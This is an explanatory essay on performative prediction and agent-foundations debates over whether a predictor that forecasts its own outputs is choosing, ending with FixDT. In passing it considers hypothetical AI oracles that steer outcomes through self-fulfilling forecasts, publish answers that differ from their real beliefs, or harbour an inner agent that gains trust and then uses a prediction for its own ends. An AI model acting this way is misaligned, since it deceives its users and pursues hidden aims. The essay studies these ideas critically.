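# Does a Predictor That Forecasts Its Own Outputs Make Decisions?

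## How a forecast can be part of what it forecasts

Some forecasts change the thing they are about. A warning of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a grim economic outlook can make investors more cautious. Statisticians and computer scientists call such forecasts *performative*. Most forecasting theory leaves them out. This does little harm in meteorology, because today's bulletin doesn't affect tomorrow's rain, but it matters more when a forecast helps cause or prevent the event it predicts. Several different forecasts may then each come true if given, and knowing more about the world may not narrow them to one. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety that studies what it is for a system to have goals and make decisions, have asked whether a machine in this position is still only predicting. Economists and sociologists worked on the human version of this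 problem long before, and some of the mathematics comes from them.

A *predictor* is a system built or trained to give accurate probabilities or samples of what will happen. Its *prior* is the weight it gives to each hypothesis before it has any data. A neural network keeps no list of hypotheses, so in that case "prior" means the network's built-in bias towards simple ones. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes that guides what a system does because of what the outcomes are. A weather model has a prior, but there is little reason to think it has a preference between rain and sun.

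Training a predictor requires a rule that assigns a reward to a forecast based on the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a rule *proper* if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability q maximizes expected reward by announcing q, and *strictly proper* if no other forecast does as well. The logarithmic rule and squared error are both strictly proper, and are written here as losses, so lower is better. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss for a forecast of p is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. The expected loss is then −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its derivative to zero gives p = q. Under squared error, the corresponding losses are (1 − p)² and p². The derivative of the expected loss is 2(p − q), so the best forecast is again q.

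Both calculations hold q fixed while p varies. McCarthy, who gave an early general account of these rules in 1956, likewise assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this assumption and then drops it. Without it, the true probability depends on the forecast. The *response function* f gives the event's true probability, f(p), once the predictor has stated the forecast p. A *fixed point* is a forecast p for which f(p) = p, so it is accurate if the predictor states it.

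Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this setting with *oracles* (AI systems that only answer questions) in mind. They use fixed points as their standard of honesty because, they argue, a reader can rely on a forecast only if it is close to what happens after its release. They also note that the logarithmic rule, with its sign reversed, is the loss developers use to train current large language models.

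### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. He illustrated it with a parable about a bank run, in which depositors hear that the bank is failing, withdraw their money, and so make it fail (Biggs 2009, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*).

A version with numbers goes as follows. A newspaper publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run this week. Depositors read it, and the true probability becomes

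f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

The formula is a convenience and comes from no data, but its shape is reasonable. A forecast of 0.2 calms people, and the chance of a run drops to about 0.10. A forecast of 0.8 alarms them, and the chance rises to about 0.90. Subtracting p and factorising gives

f(p) − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

which is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1. So the newspaper has three accurate forecasts available: no run, an even chance, and a certain run.

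The fixed points differ in whether nearby forecasts move towards them or away from them. Suppose the newspaper starts at 0.40 and each week publishes the probability that its last forecast produced. The forecasts fall from 0.40 to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10, 0.03 and on towards 0. If it starts at 0.60, they rise to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90, 0.97 and on towards 1. The slope of f, which is 6p(1 − p), explains this. If a forecast is a small distance d from a fixed point, the probability it produces is roughly d times the slope away, so a slope between −1 and 1 shrinks the gap and a steeper one widens it. The outer fixed points are *attracting* and the middle one is *repelling*.

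| Forecast | Slope of f | Nearby forecasts | Expected log loss | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | move towards it | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | move away from it | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | move towards it | 0 | 0 |

The losses in the table come from putting q = p into the earlier formulas. At a fixed point the expected log loss is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and equals ln 2, about 0.693, at p = 1/2. The forecast of 1/2 correctly gives the probability of a run, but it still scores badly because the outcome remains a coin toss. Since the forecasts of 0 and 1 score equally well, a newspaper that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer "no run" to "certain run", although the depositors have a strong reason to.

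More evidence would not help. Even if the newspaper knew f exactly, including the temperament of every depositor, it could not work out whether a run was coming until something determined what it would print.

The tie can also occur between forecasts that fall short of certainty. A bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows the same pattern with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The slopes there are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so the outer two attract. The expected log losses are 0.325, 0.673 and 0.325, so forecasts of 10 per cent and 90 per cent tie exactly. The tie does require the outer fixed points to be symmetric around 0.5. If they had been 0.1 and 0.8, log loss would have favoured 0.1, only because the outcome is easier to predict in that world.

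The scoring rule also no longer guarantees that an accurate forecast gets the best expected score. In the newspaper's case, a forecast of 0.40 is wrong because it produces a probability of 0.352, yet its expected log loss is about 0.654, slightly lower than that of the accurate forecast of 1/2. Whether accurate answers exist is a separate question from how such incentives, and training more generally, push a system towards one answer.

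### When an accurate forecast exists

For a single event, a fixed point exists whenever f is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps. The graph of f(p) against p lies in a square with sides from 0 to 1, and its fixed points are where it meets the diagonal f(p) = p. The graph cannot be below the diagonal at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts over any finite number of outcomes. It guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more, and the theorem doesn't show how to find them.

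The guarantee fails if the curve has a jump. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example based on the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of many infections exceeds 1/2. Distancing always prevents many infections, and doing nothing always leads to them. Any forecast above 1/2 therefore makes the true probability 0, and any forecast of 1/2 or less makes it 1. The curve jumps over the diagonal, so every possible forecast is wrong.

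Before the 1950s, some economists thought self-defeating cases like this one were typical. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. Two 1954 articles answered him with fixed-point theorems: *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, and one by Herbert Simon on how election polls affect the vote.

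*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out the argument that a published price forecast can be correct even though it affects the price. Suppliers act on the price they expect, and the forecast shifts their expectations, so the eventual price is a function of the forecast. If that function is continuous and bounded, some forecast equals the price it brings about. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events publicly is predicting them privately in the first place. But Palacio-Vera cautions that to find the correct forecast, the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast, and may never learn it.

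Others attacked the use of the theorem itself. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), published in *Inquiry*, tried to refute Simon's proof by arguing that its real burden is sociological, not mathematical. Simon replied in the same issue and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). In a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, *In short*, Barrow (1998) objected that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices.

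Barrow's point is sound for a single official with a sharp threshold, as in the Covid case, but much weaker for a crowd. Each depositor either withdraws or stays, but if depositors panic at different levels of p, the chance of a run can rise smoothly, and the theorem only needs f to be continuous. Continuity is still an assumption about how people behave, so the critics in *Inquiry* also had a point. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a model of a whole exchange economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

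Perdomo's own method avoids the problem of jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. In the Covid case, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between a number just under 1/2 and one just over it. Many infections would follow half the time, so the average forecast would match the average outcome. This is a weaker kind of accuracy, because anyone who separated the low forecasts from the high ones would find that all of them were badly off. Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass demanding calibration tests and still have the worst squared error available, much as the newspaper does when it forecasts 1/2.

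The 1954 work was meant to show that at least one correct public prediction exists. In the bank example, the problem is that there can be more than one, because of how depositors respond to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. If everyone is a hermit, f falls as p rises, and a continuous falling curve meets the diagonal exactly once. Depositors are trackers, so f rises with p and can meet the diagonal more than once. A smooth f can have two or more fixed points only if its slope is at least 1 somewhere, which means that a small change in the forecast there moves the true probability by at least as much.

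### How an answer reaches its subject

The newspaper's forecast affects the chance of a bank run because people react to it. Published polls may work in the same way, by drawing voters to the majority side, although *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?*, a paper from Stanford's business school, describes the empirical literature on this bandwagon effect as surprisingly limited. A forecast can affect its subject in this way only if someone reads it. If the newspaper locks its forecast in a safe until the week is over, f becomes a flat line, and its only fixed point is the chance of a run had there been no forecast.

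Even a forecast locked in a safe can be correlated with the outcome if other copies of the predictor influence that outcome. Suppose a software company runs thousands of copies of one predictor, and one copy forecasts the bank run in secret. Meanwhile, depositors all over the city ask other copies the same question. Those copies have the same internal settings and receive the same input, so they give the same answer, and the depositors act on it. The secret forecast influences nobody, but the chance of a run still varies with it just as it would if the forecast were public. Random variation between copies, or differently worded questions, would weaken this correlation.

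Whether this second case counts depends on how a correct forecast is defined. Boeken and colleagues define it by imagining that someone sets the forecast from outside and changes nothing else. Under that definition, the other copies would not change, and f would be flat. Oesterheld and colleagues ask what the forecaster should believe *given that* it has made the forecast, which includes what the forecast implies about the copies. The definition of f as the true probability once the predictor has stated p follows the second approach.

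The shortest route is a question about the output itself. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software around it then draws a word with those probabilities. During training on text that people wrote, the next word is already on the page, and the model's forecast can be wrong. When the model is writing, its own forecast produces the word. Take a place where only "yes" or "no" can come next, and let p be the probability that the model gives to "yes". The word "yes" then appears with probability p, whatever p is. So

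f(p) = p for every p from 0 to 1,

and every answer is accurate. A question of this kind, about the predictor's own output and with every forecast a fixed point, is an *unconstrained question*. The equality is exact only if the software draws at the model's own probabilities. Developers can also have it take the likelier word every time. In that case f jumps from 0 to 1 at the halfway mark, and the two certain forecasts are the only accurate ones, apart from a possible third at 1/2 if the software breaks ties by chance.

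The curve now lies on the diagonal, so its slope is 1 everywhere and no fixed point attracts or repels. A sequence like the newspaper's that starts at 0.37 stays there. Expected log loss is still lower at the ends than in the middle, and still equal at both ends. With 50,000 possible next words instead of two, 50,000 certainties tie. In the bank example, a thorough study of depositors narrows the candidates to three, but here no fact about the outside world rules out any answer. Whatever in the model determines which word it outputs is its *selection rule*, whether or not anyone designed it. Some writers on agent foundations hold that a predictor which settles such a question is choosing.

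## The argument that self-prediction is choice

The claim that such a predictor is choosing appears in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story that agent foundations researcher Abram Demski posted on the online forum LessWrong in October 2019. In the story, an intern, an engineer, a mathematician and an economist argue over a machine that makes predictions about anything. The intern thinks that because the machine's answers affect events, several answers could each be valid, and the machine would have to choose between them somehow.

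The engineer goes further and argues that because the machine keeps one set of probabilities for everything, its answer to a question is the same thing as the observation it expects. The probability of an observation, given that the machine predicts it, is then the probability of an event given itself, which must be one. This is right when the question is about the machine's own answer, but wrong for the bank, where a run and a printed forecast of a run are separate events and the depositors determine how likely the forecast is to cause a run.

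Demski did not endorse any of the characters' views. A few days later he wrote that he was very uncertain about all of it, and that the ending was partly meant to show that nobody in the story had got it right. He also agreed with a criticism from Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, that the characters discuss only how the machine behaves in the long run and ignore the tendencies it starts with.

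The same week John Maxwell, another LessWrong writer, replied that an ordinary predictor would probably not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, and offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain crisply what might go wrong with one. A month later, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell (2019) described several ways such prophecies could still arise. In December a writer using the name jollybard made the strongest claim, arguing in *On decision-prediction fixed points* (2019) that predicting oneself well enough amounts to deciding.

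### Six premises and three conclusions

Put in order, the argument has six premises.

1. The predictor's model of the world includes its own output and what that output will bring about.
2. For some questions, several answers are self-consistent, so each would be accurate if the predictor gave it.
3. Evidence about the world does not decide among these answers.
4. The predictor gives one of them.
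5. Something in the system settles which one it gives.
6. The answer it gives makes the outcome so.

The newspaper in the bank example satisfies all six, provided that it knows how depositors will react.

How much this shows depends on what "choosing" means. On the weakest reading, a predictor chooses when its output settles a fact that the evidence left open. This requires several self-consistent answers, evidence that doesn't favor one over another, a predictor that gives one of them, and an effect on the outcome (premises 2, 3, 4 and 6). The predictor doesn't have to model its own output, since depositors would react the same way to a newspaper whose forecast took no account of its readers. This reading also requires very little from premise 5. The newspaper could toss a coin between "no run" and "certain run". Its forecast would be accurate and would determine whether there was a run,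 but few people would say that the coin had made a decision.

A stronger conclusion is that the system optimizes, meaning that out of the many answers it could give, it reliably picks ones that do well by some measure. A coin toss can't do this, because whatever settles the answer has to compare candidates, or work in a way that amounts to comparing them. The measure could simply be the accuracy score, because a score can rank answers that the evidence supports equally. In one proof, Oesterheld and colleagues start from a case in which every forecast is a fixed point and show that under a strictly proper scoring rule, one forecast still earns a higher expected score than another. A newspaper that picked its forecast by expected score would be optimizing, but it would still be indifferent to whether a run happened.

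The strongest conclusion is that the system has goals. Here the first premise becomes necessary, because a system can only favour an answer for the sake of its outcome if it represents what the answer will bring about. The conclusion also needs a stronger version of premise 5, in which the selection rule ranks outcomes and the ranking holds up when circumstances change. A newspaper that prints "no run" because it wants the bank to survive would start predicting a run if its readers came to stay calm only when it predicted one. A newspaper that prints "no run" out of habit, or because 0 is the first number it tries, would keep printing "no run". How to test for this difference is a separate problem, and the six premises don't guarantee that a given selection rule would pass.

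### A predictor that does not recognise itself

Maxwell's first objection is to the first premise. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Scott Garrabrant observe that traditional models of rational action treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment, with no need to reason about itself. Maxwell thought that machine-learning algorithms are already like this in practice and called them "Cartesian dualists". Such an algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself as it would in any other data. Its model of the world may well contain a machine that makes accurate forecasts, but nothing in the model identifies that machine as the algorithm itself.

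This might avoid the problem because the answer does not exist while the predictor is working it out, so it cannot be among the inputs. The predictor turns inputs into an answer and stops. Checking whether the answer would still be correct once published is an extra step that somebody has to build in or the system has to learn.

Maxwell contrasts this with a well-known stock analyst who thinks a company's shares are overvalued and will still be in a month. Before publishing a column saying so, the analyst realises that it would make investors sell until the shares were no longer overvalued. So the analyst drops the column and looks for a fixed point, meaning a column that would still be true after people had read it. A dualist predictor would have published the first column, since it has no stake in looking right.

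In the bank example, suppose that past issues of the newspaper have put the chance of a run at about 0.20, and a dualist predictor now writes the forecast. It treats what the newspaper will print as one more unknown, guesses from past issues that this will be 0.20, works out how depositors would respond to that figure and answers 0.10. The newspaper prints 0.10, and the true chance falls to 0.03. The predictor had no open choice, because its data and method fixed the answer. Its forecast was also wrong, although several accurate forecasts were available.

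So dualism does block the argument here, but it makes the predictor less accurate. It does much less to block the argument when the question is unconstrained, such as one about a language model's own next word. A dualist predictor cannot be wrong about such a question, but its answer still settles a fact that the evidence left open, so the weakest conclusion holds.

One commenter on Maxwell's first reply argued that machine learning's bias towards simple models makes a capable predictor less likely to stay dualist. If the training data force a predictor to form some model of itself, it would hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its model of the world. A simpler network would use the same machinery for both, which would connect the self-model to the self. Maxwell answered that a network has no special access to its own workings, much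 as people do not understand neuroscience merely by having brains. The commenter replied that people do have good models of themselves, if not of their neurons, and that this is the kind of model that matters.

I found no experiments on either side of the exchange. Both arguments are about what would be simple for a learner, which is hard to judge by reasoning alone.

Another commenter traced the disagreement to how the predictor learns. If it trains on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, its answers cannot affect the data, and it may well stay dualist. If it makes live forecasts and learns from what follows them, training will favour versions that take their own influence into account. Maxwell accepted the distinction and said he had the first kind of training in mind.

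### How self-fulfilling answers come back

In his second reply, Maxwell argued that a predictor can arrive at self-fulfilling answers without any self-awareness. Its model only needs to contain some forecaster that is always right. This could be the predictor itself, seen from outside as a box whose forecasts always seem to come true, or a different machine.

Suppose predictor A is drafting an account of next week, and its record shows that predictor B is extremely accurate. In the first draft, B publishes a 0.60 chance of a bank run. A works out how depositors would react to that forecast and gets a 0.65 chance. B's forecast is now wrong, which is implausible under A's model, so A changes it to 0.65 in the draft. Depositors would react to the new forecast too, so A has to revise the draft again. The revisions follow the same path as the newspaper's weekly forecasts and end with B correctly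 predicting that a run is certain. If B's forecast in the first draft had been 0.40, the revisions would have ended with no run.

This depends on the predictor revising its story until the parts agree. A predictor that worked strictly forward in time would not enter the loop. When a reader asked for more detail, Maxwell also conceded that the loop might stall. Correcting B's forecast makes one part of the story more plausible but can make another part less so, and the story as a whole may not become more plausible. He still expected a good search to reach a fixed point, because a story in which B is right and people react sensibly is among the most plausible.

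Beam search, which builds many candidate stories in parallel and repeatedly drops the least probable, can find self-fulfilling prophecies by elimination. Maxwell imagines a beam search with a million candidates, each giving B a different answer to an important question. In most of them B's forecast turns out to be false. A's model assigns this a very low probability, so the search drops those stories and keeps the ones in which B made a self-fulfilling prophecy. But several different prophecies may be self-fulfilling. In the bank example, stories with a correctly predicted run and stories with a correctly predicted calm could both remain, and the pruning gives no reason to prefer either.

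Repeated use can have the same effect without a clever search. Operators ask the predictor the same question repeatedly, and each time its data include its previous answer and people's reaction to it. The answer changes from one round to the next until it settles. Two predictors with no information about themselves can also settle on answers this way if each one's data include the other's forecasts.

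In a comment on Maxwell's first reply, Demski gave an example involving a person who often asks the machine what they are going to do and tends to do whatever it predicts. The predictions make the person's behaviour a little more regular. The machine learns these regularities, especially the ones that work well as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Neither the person nor the machine is trying to find a fixed point, but Demski thought that together they were carrying out an optimization. He added that if a predictor anticipated this process, more of the convergence could happen inside its own computation.

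That example makes the second conclusion hard to apply to the predictor. Something is optimizing, on Demski's account, but the optimization would stop if the person stopped following suggestions, even with the machine unchanged. Attributing the optimization to the machine becomes more natural as more of the loop takes place inside it.

A different comment shows how a predictor's beliefs about itself could determine which self-fulfilling prophecy it makes. In the example, a dualist predictor has somehow come to believe that the metal box on the desk makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Its owner asks how likely some digital records are to survive for a hundred years. The predictor reasons that this depends on how well the owner protects them, which depends on the box's answer. The less safe the records seem, the more the owner will rely on paper and the more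 paperclips the owner will need. The predictor concludes that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. Since the predictor is the box, it gives that answer, and the answer is correct.

Even if facts about depositors cannot pick out a forecast, facts about the predictor can, as they do in the paperclip case. This does not get round premise 3, because the supposed fact about the predictor is true only if the predictor relies on it. A predictor whose self-model described the box as minimizing paperclips would have been just as accurate. Such a system would also behave as if it had a goal, but only because its model of the world contains a description of one. The comment's main weakness as a prediction about real systems is that it does not explain how that odd description would get into the model.

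### Predictors that never settle

Premise 4, that the predictor gives a self-consistent answer, is questionable. In his follow-up, Demski wrote that most learning algorithms do not really choose a fixed point and are not guaranteed to reach one. Ordinary learning algorithms adjust their outputs towards what they have observed, and if the observations keep changing in response, the outputs may cycle or wander indefinitely. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own future beliefs, is an exception. It explicitly looks for fixed points through an exhaustive search that requires a great deal of computation.

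A predictor can circle even when the response function is simple. Suppose drivers avoid a road in proportion to the forecast chance of a jam, p, so that the actual chance is f(p) = 1 − p. The only accurate forecast is 1/2. A predictor that starts at 0.3 and keeps replacing its forecast with the resulting chance goes to 0.7, then back to 0.3, and repeats this forever.

Demski's comparison with fashion helps explain how forecasts can wander. Publicising a trend can lock it in, as it long did with neckties in business, but a style can also lose its appeal once everybody has adopted it. The formula f(p) = 4p(1 − p) combines the two effects, where p is the forecast chance that a randomly chosen person will wear the style and f(p) is the actual chance once the forecast is public. Low forecasts encourage people to wear it and high ones put them off. Two forecasts are accurate, 0 and 3/4, but the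 slopes there are 4 and −2, so forecasts that start near either one move away from it. Starting from 0.30, successive forecasts are 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.32, and from almost any starting point the sequence never settles. Both accurate forecasts are self-consistent and the evidence can't favour one over the other, but a predictor that learns by correcting itself gives neither.

A predictor that simulates itself can also fall into an infinite regress. Maxwell's dualist machine models most of the world coarsely and models whatever matters to the question in detail. If its own next forecast matters, it simulates itself in detail, the simulated machine does the same, and so on. A naive implementation never produces an answer, which Maxwell considered useless but not necessarily dangerous. A more careful design would detect the regress and switch to a cruder self-model.

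He later saw that the regress could also end by accident. Suppose the machine underestimates its own computing power, so that each simulated copy has less than the one above it, and a copy near the bottom crashes first. The copy above it predicts what the world would do after a crashed forecast. The next one up predicts what the world would do after that forecast, and so on to the top, with each level applying the response function once more. In the bank example, if the lowest working copy starts from 0.60, six further levels bring the forecast to 0.998, and if it starts from 0.40, they bring it to 0.002. The predictor ends up very close to a self-consistent answer, and the starting value left by the crash determines which one.

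That is a selection rule, since the term covers whatever determines the answer, but it is a poor candidate for a decision. It also shows how little premise 5 claims, since something always determines a deterministic program's output. The premise is therefore almost impossible to deny, but too weak to support a conclusion about goals by itself.

None of these failures arises for the unconstrained question. When every forecast is a fixed point, a predictor cannot cycle past the accurate ones or move away from them, and it does not need to simulate itself to find one. The premise that it gives a self-consistent answer then holds automatically. The argument is strongest when the forecast is about the output itself, and it depends more on the details of the algorithm as the subject of the forecast moves further from the output.

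### A predictor that samples its answers

Another comment on Maxwell's first reply works through a small model of a machine asked for something long, such as the next president's inaugural speech. The commenter points out that the machine cannot list a probability for every possible speech, and that the most probable speech might be very untypical. The sensible design is to draw a speech at random according to the machine's probabilities, which is how language models usually write.

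In the model, the predictor announces one of two outcomes, A or B, on each round, drawing it at random according to its current probabilities. If it announces A, A happens 99 per cent of the time. If it announces B, B always happens. The predictor does not account for this influence. It treats the outcomes as flips of a coin with a fixed unknown bias and updates its estimate of the bias by Bayes' rule. If it announces B half the time, B happens in 50.5 per cent of rounds, so its estimate for B rises slightly, it announces B more often, and B becomes more common again. The process is stable only when the predictor announces B every time.

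This predictor does not model its own output, so the first premise is false of it. It still moves toward the most reliably self-fulfilling answer. The commenter expected any sufficiently good learner to behave similarly, reasoning that it must at least roughly imitate Bayesian updating.

The drift is very weak, though. If p is the chance of announcing A, the chance that A happens is 0.99p. After n rounds, a new observation moves the estimate by only about 1/n of the gap between them, so the expected share of A shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.01). Halving it takes about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) times as many rounds. Over any realistic period, the predictor's announcements would depend mostly on its prior and on chance outcomes in the early rounds.

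If announcing A were also certain to bring about A, there would be no drift, and the question would be unconstrained. The model would then be Pólya's urn. Someone draws a ball from an urn holding one red and one black ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The proportion of red always settles, but at a different value each time, and with this starting mix every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A predictor that learned from its own sampled answers in this way would develop a stable habit and forecast it with perfect accuracy. An observer might take the habit for a preference, although it came from early luck and a rerun would produce a different one.

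The same commenter suggested a more direct way for a predictor to end up with goals. A powerful predictor's hypotheses might include intelligent agents with their own aims. Such a hypothesis could gain weight by predicting correctly for a long time, then use one influential prediction for its own ends. If that prediction were self-fulfilling, the hypothesis would gain still more weight. The third conclusion would then be true of an agent inside the predictor, but the commenter assumes that agent from the start rather than deriving it from self-reference.

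### Predicting oneself well enough to decide

Jollybard's essay reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. An agent that models itself well enough is modelling its own thoughts, so in the limit, predicting its next action and deciding on it become the same process. Conversely, someone who has decided what to do and does not suffer from *akrasia* (failing to do what one has resolved to do) has thereby predicted their next action correctly.

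The essay then uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system of the usual kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Jollybard applies this to an agent that accepts a sentence of the form "if I come to believe X, then X is true", and infers that the agent must eventually believe X. In the essay's everyday example, people who think they are competent work to improve and become competent, while people who think they are incompetent give up and stay that way. Both beliefs are fixed points, meaning that holding them makes them true. Jollybard concludes that the agent's real decision is which fixed point to adopt, and that it should adopt the most effective one.

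The theorem does not support that last step. If a reasoner that works purely by proof accepts both "if I can prove that I am competent, I am" and "if I can prove that I am not competent, I am not", it will prove both conclusions and contradict itself before it can choose between them. Jollybard sees this danger and relies on the word "eventually", arguing that an agent that forms its beliefs gradually has time to choose among them first. But then the choice, and the standard of effectiveness behind it, come from outside the theorem. The essay is tentative on this point because its author had no account of what it means to ask what a fixed program would have done differently.

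Readers mostly objected to the treatment of akrasia. One described a person as two agents sharing a skull. The planner makes plans and writes blog posts, while the other agent likes lying in bed and has at least partial control of the body. The planner can predict exactly how the morning will go, including the late start, but the prediction changes nothing. Jollybard replied that akrasia is a failure to predict oneself, but the planner in this example predicts correctly.

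The planner lacks a link from the forecast to the act (premise 6). A forecast can serve as a decision only if whatever controls the action follows it. That link is loose for people, depends on thousands of other people for depositors, and is part of the software for a language model's next word. Demski returned to the idea in 2023 with FixDT, a decision theory in which an agent has no separate list of actions and acts by settling on self-fulfilling beliefs.

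## Turning self-prediction into a decision procedure

FixDT develops a simpler, earlier proposal that Alex Mennen set out in *When Wishful Thinking Works*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, and credited to Scott Garrabrant. Suppose a sugar pill cures an ailment provided that the patient believes it will, even if the patient knows it is only sugar. A patient who expects a cure will be right, and so will one who expects none. Mennen advises expecting the cure, because both beliefs are accurate but only that one makes the patient better. More generally, an agent facing several fixed points should adopt the one with the highest *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

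Mennen then extends the rule to actions. An agent in ordinary decision theory compares its options and takes the best one. Mennen considers an agent that acts as it believes it will act. If it believes it will turn left with probability 0.3, it turns left with probability 0.3. Every distribution over actions is then a fixed point, just as every distribution over the next word is for a language model.

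Take two actions, A worth 10 and B worth 4, and let q be the probability that the agent gives to A. Since q is also the chance that it takes A,

expected utility = 10q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 6q.

This rises with q, so the best fixed point is q = 1. The agent becomes certain that it will take A, and then takes it. An ordinary expected utility maximizer would also take A. The result holds for any number of actions, because expected utility is a weighted average of their values, which can't exceed the largest of them.

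This is a much clearer case for treating prediction as decision than the argument from Löb's theorem. The agent only settles on an accurate belief about itself, yet it behaves as a textbook decision-maker would. But accuracy did not determine the choice of q = 1, because q = 0 and q = 1 score equally well under log loss and only the values 10 and 4 distinguish them.

### Why keep to accurate beliefs?

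Mennen's objection to the rule is that an agent that cares about outcomes could work out what each belief would bring about and adopt the most useful one, accurate or not. This makes no difference for the two actions, since every belief about them is accurate, but it matters for a weaker placebo. Suppose a patient who assigns probability p to recovery recovers with probability 0.2 + 0.5p. The only accurate belief is 0.4, but a patient who was certain of recovery would have a 0.7 chance of it, so certainty looks like the better belief.

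Mennen replies that nobody can choose an inaccurate belief for this reason. A patient who adopts certainty because it leads to a 0.7 chance of recovery is planning around 0.7, and so really believes the chance is 0.7. The body responds to the real belief, which lowers the chance to 0.55. A patient who foresees that will expect 0.55, which gives 0.475, and the same reasoning continues down to 0.4.

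The reply works only if the world responds to the same belief that guides the choice. That is plausible for the patient, but it fails for a newspaper, which can print one number and privately expect another. If a false forecast would calm depositors more than any accurate one, an editor who wanted to save the bank could print it without believing it. An oracle could do the same if its published answers can differ from its working probabilities. Somebody would have to impose a rule of honesty requiring such a system to keep to fixed points, and Mennen's argument gives it no reason to comply.

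### Beliefs as maps

Garrabrant also coined the name FixDT, short for "fixed-point decision theory". Demski wrote up the theory in *FixDT* (2023), crediting the ideas to himself, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and several others.

Most decision theories start by giving the agent a probability distribution over what might happen. Demski illustrates why this fails with the hidden railway platform in the Harry Potter books, which a traveller can reach only by believing that the wall in front of it will let them through. An agent that starts with fixed probabilities can't choose to believe this, because those probabilities already determine whether it does.

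FixDT therefore defines a belief as a map, b, from one probability distribution to another. The input is a distribution the agent might hold, and the output is how likely each outcome would be if the agent held it. So b is the agent's estimate of the response function f. An ordinary prior is the special case in which b returns the same distribution for every input, as with a forecast locked in a safe.

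An agent can average the outputs of several of these maps, giving more weight to the ones it trusts more. This average can combine partial knowledge in a way that an average of ordinary probabilities can't. Suppose one map encodes only that the chance of rain today is 1/5, and adjusts any distribution just enough to fit. Another encodes only that today and tomorrow will be both rainy or both dry, and rules out every other case. Whatever the weights, the mixture has a fixed point at which each day has a 1/5 chance of rain and the two days always match. This is the only fixed point at which "rain on both days" and "dry on both days" are both possible.

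The agent then settles on a distribution p that meets two constraints. The *epistemic constraint* requires p to be a fixed point of the agent's map, so b(p) = p. The *instrumental constraint* requires p to have the highest expected utility among these fixed points. Demski also requires b to be continuous, so that a fixed point always exists, and suggests thinking of continuity as a limit on how precisely an agent knows itself. A sudden drop like the one in the Covid example then becomes a steep slope, and the agent can settle close to 1/2.

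So far the agent has chosen only what to believe. Demski wires the agent's motors to its beliefs, so once the agent has settled its beliefs, it needs no second procedure to choose its actions. A robot's motor might run with exactly the probability that the robot assigns to its running, or it might run whenever that probability exceeds 3/4. The exact rule matters little as long as the motor runs if the robot is sure it will and stays off if the robot is sure it won't.

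Most decision theories begin with a list of things the agent can do, but FixDT counts any event that responds to the agent's probabilities as an action. Demski compares typing with commanding an army. The fingers and the troops both move as the typist and the general expect, and the theory treats them the same way. It also does not distinguish a robot that moves its own arm from a newspaper that starts a bank run.

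FixDT stipulates the utility function and uses it in the instrumental constraint. In the bank example, the epistemic constraint leaves the newspaper with three candidates, 0, 1/2 and 1. The newspaper will print 0 if its utility function counts a run as a loss, and 1 if its owner has bet against the bank and its utility function reflects the bet. In both cases it knows the same things about depositors, follows FixDT exactly and prints an accurate forecast. In the example with two actions, swapping their values gives an expected utility of 10 − 6q, and the agent becomes equally certain that it will take B.

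Without the instrumental constraint, the predictor has a set of accurate answers and no instruction for choosing among them. FixDT therefore makes a strong case that self-prediction can replace the usual method of choosing actions, as long as someone supplies a utility function. It does not argue that a system trained only to predict contains anything that serves the same purpose as a utility function.

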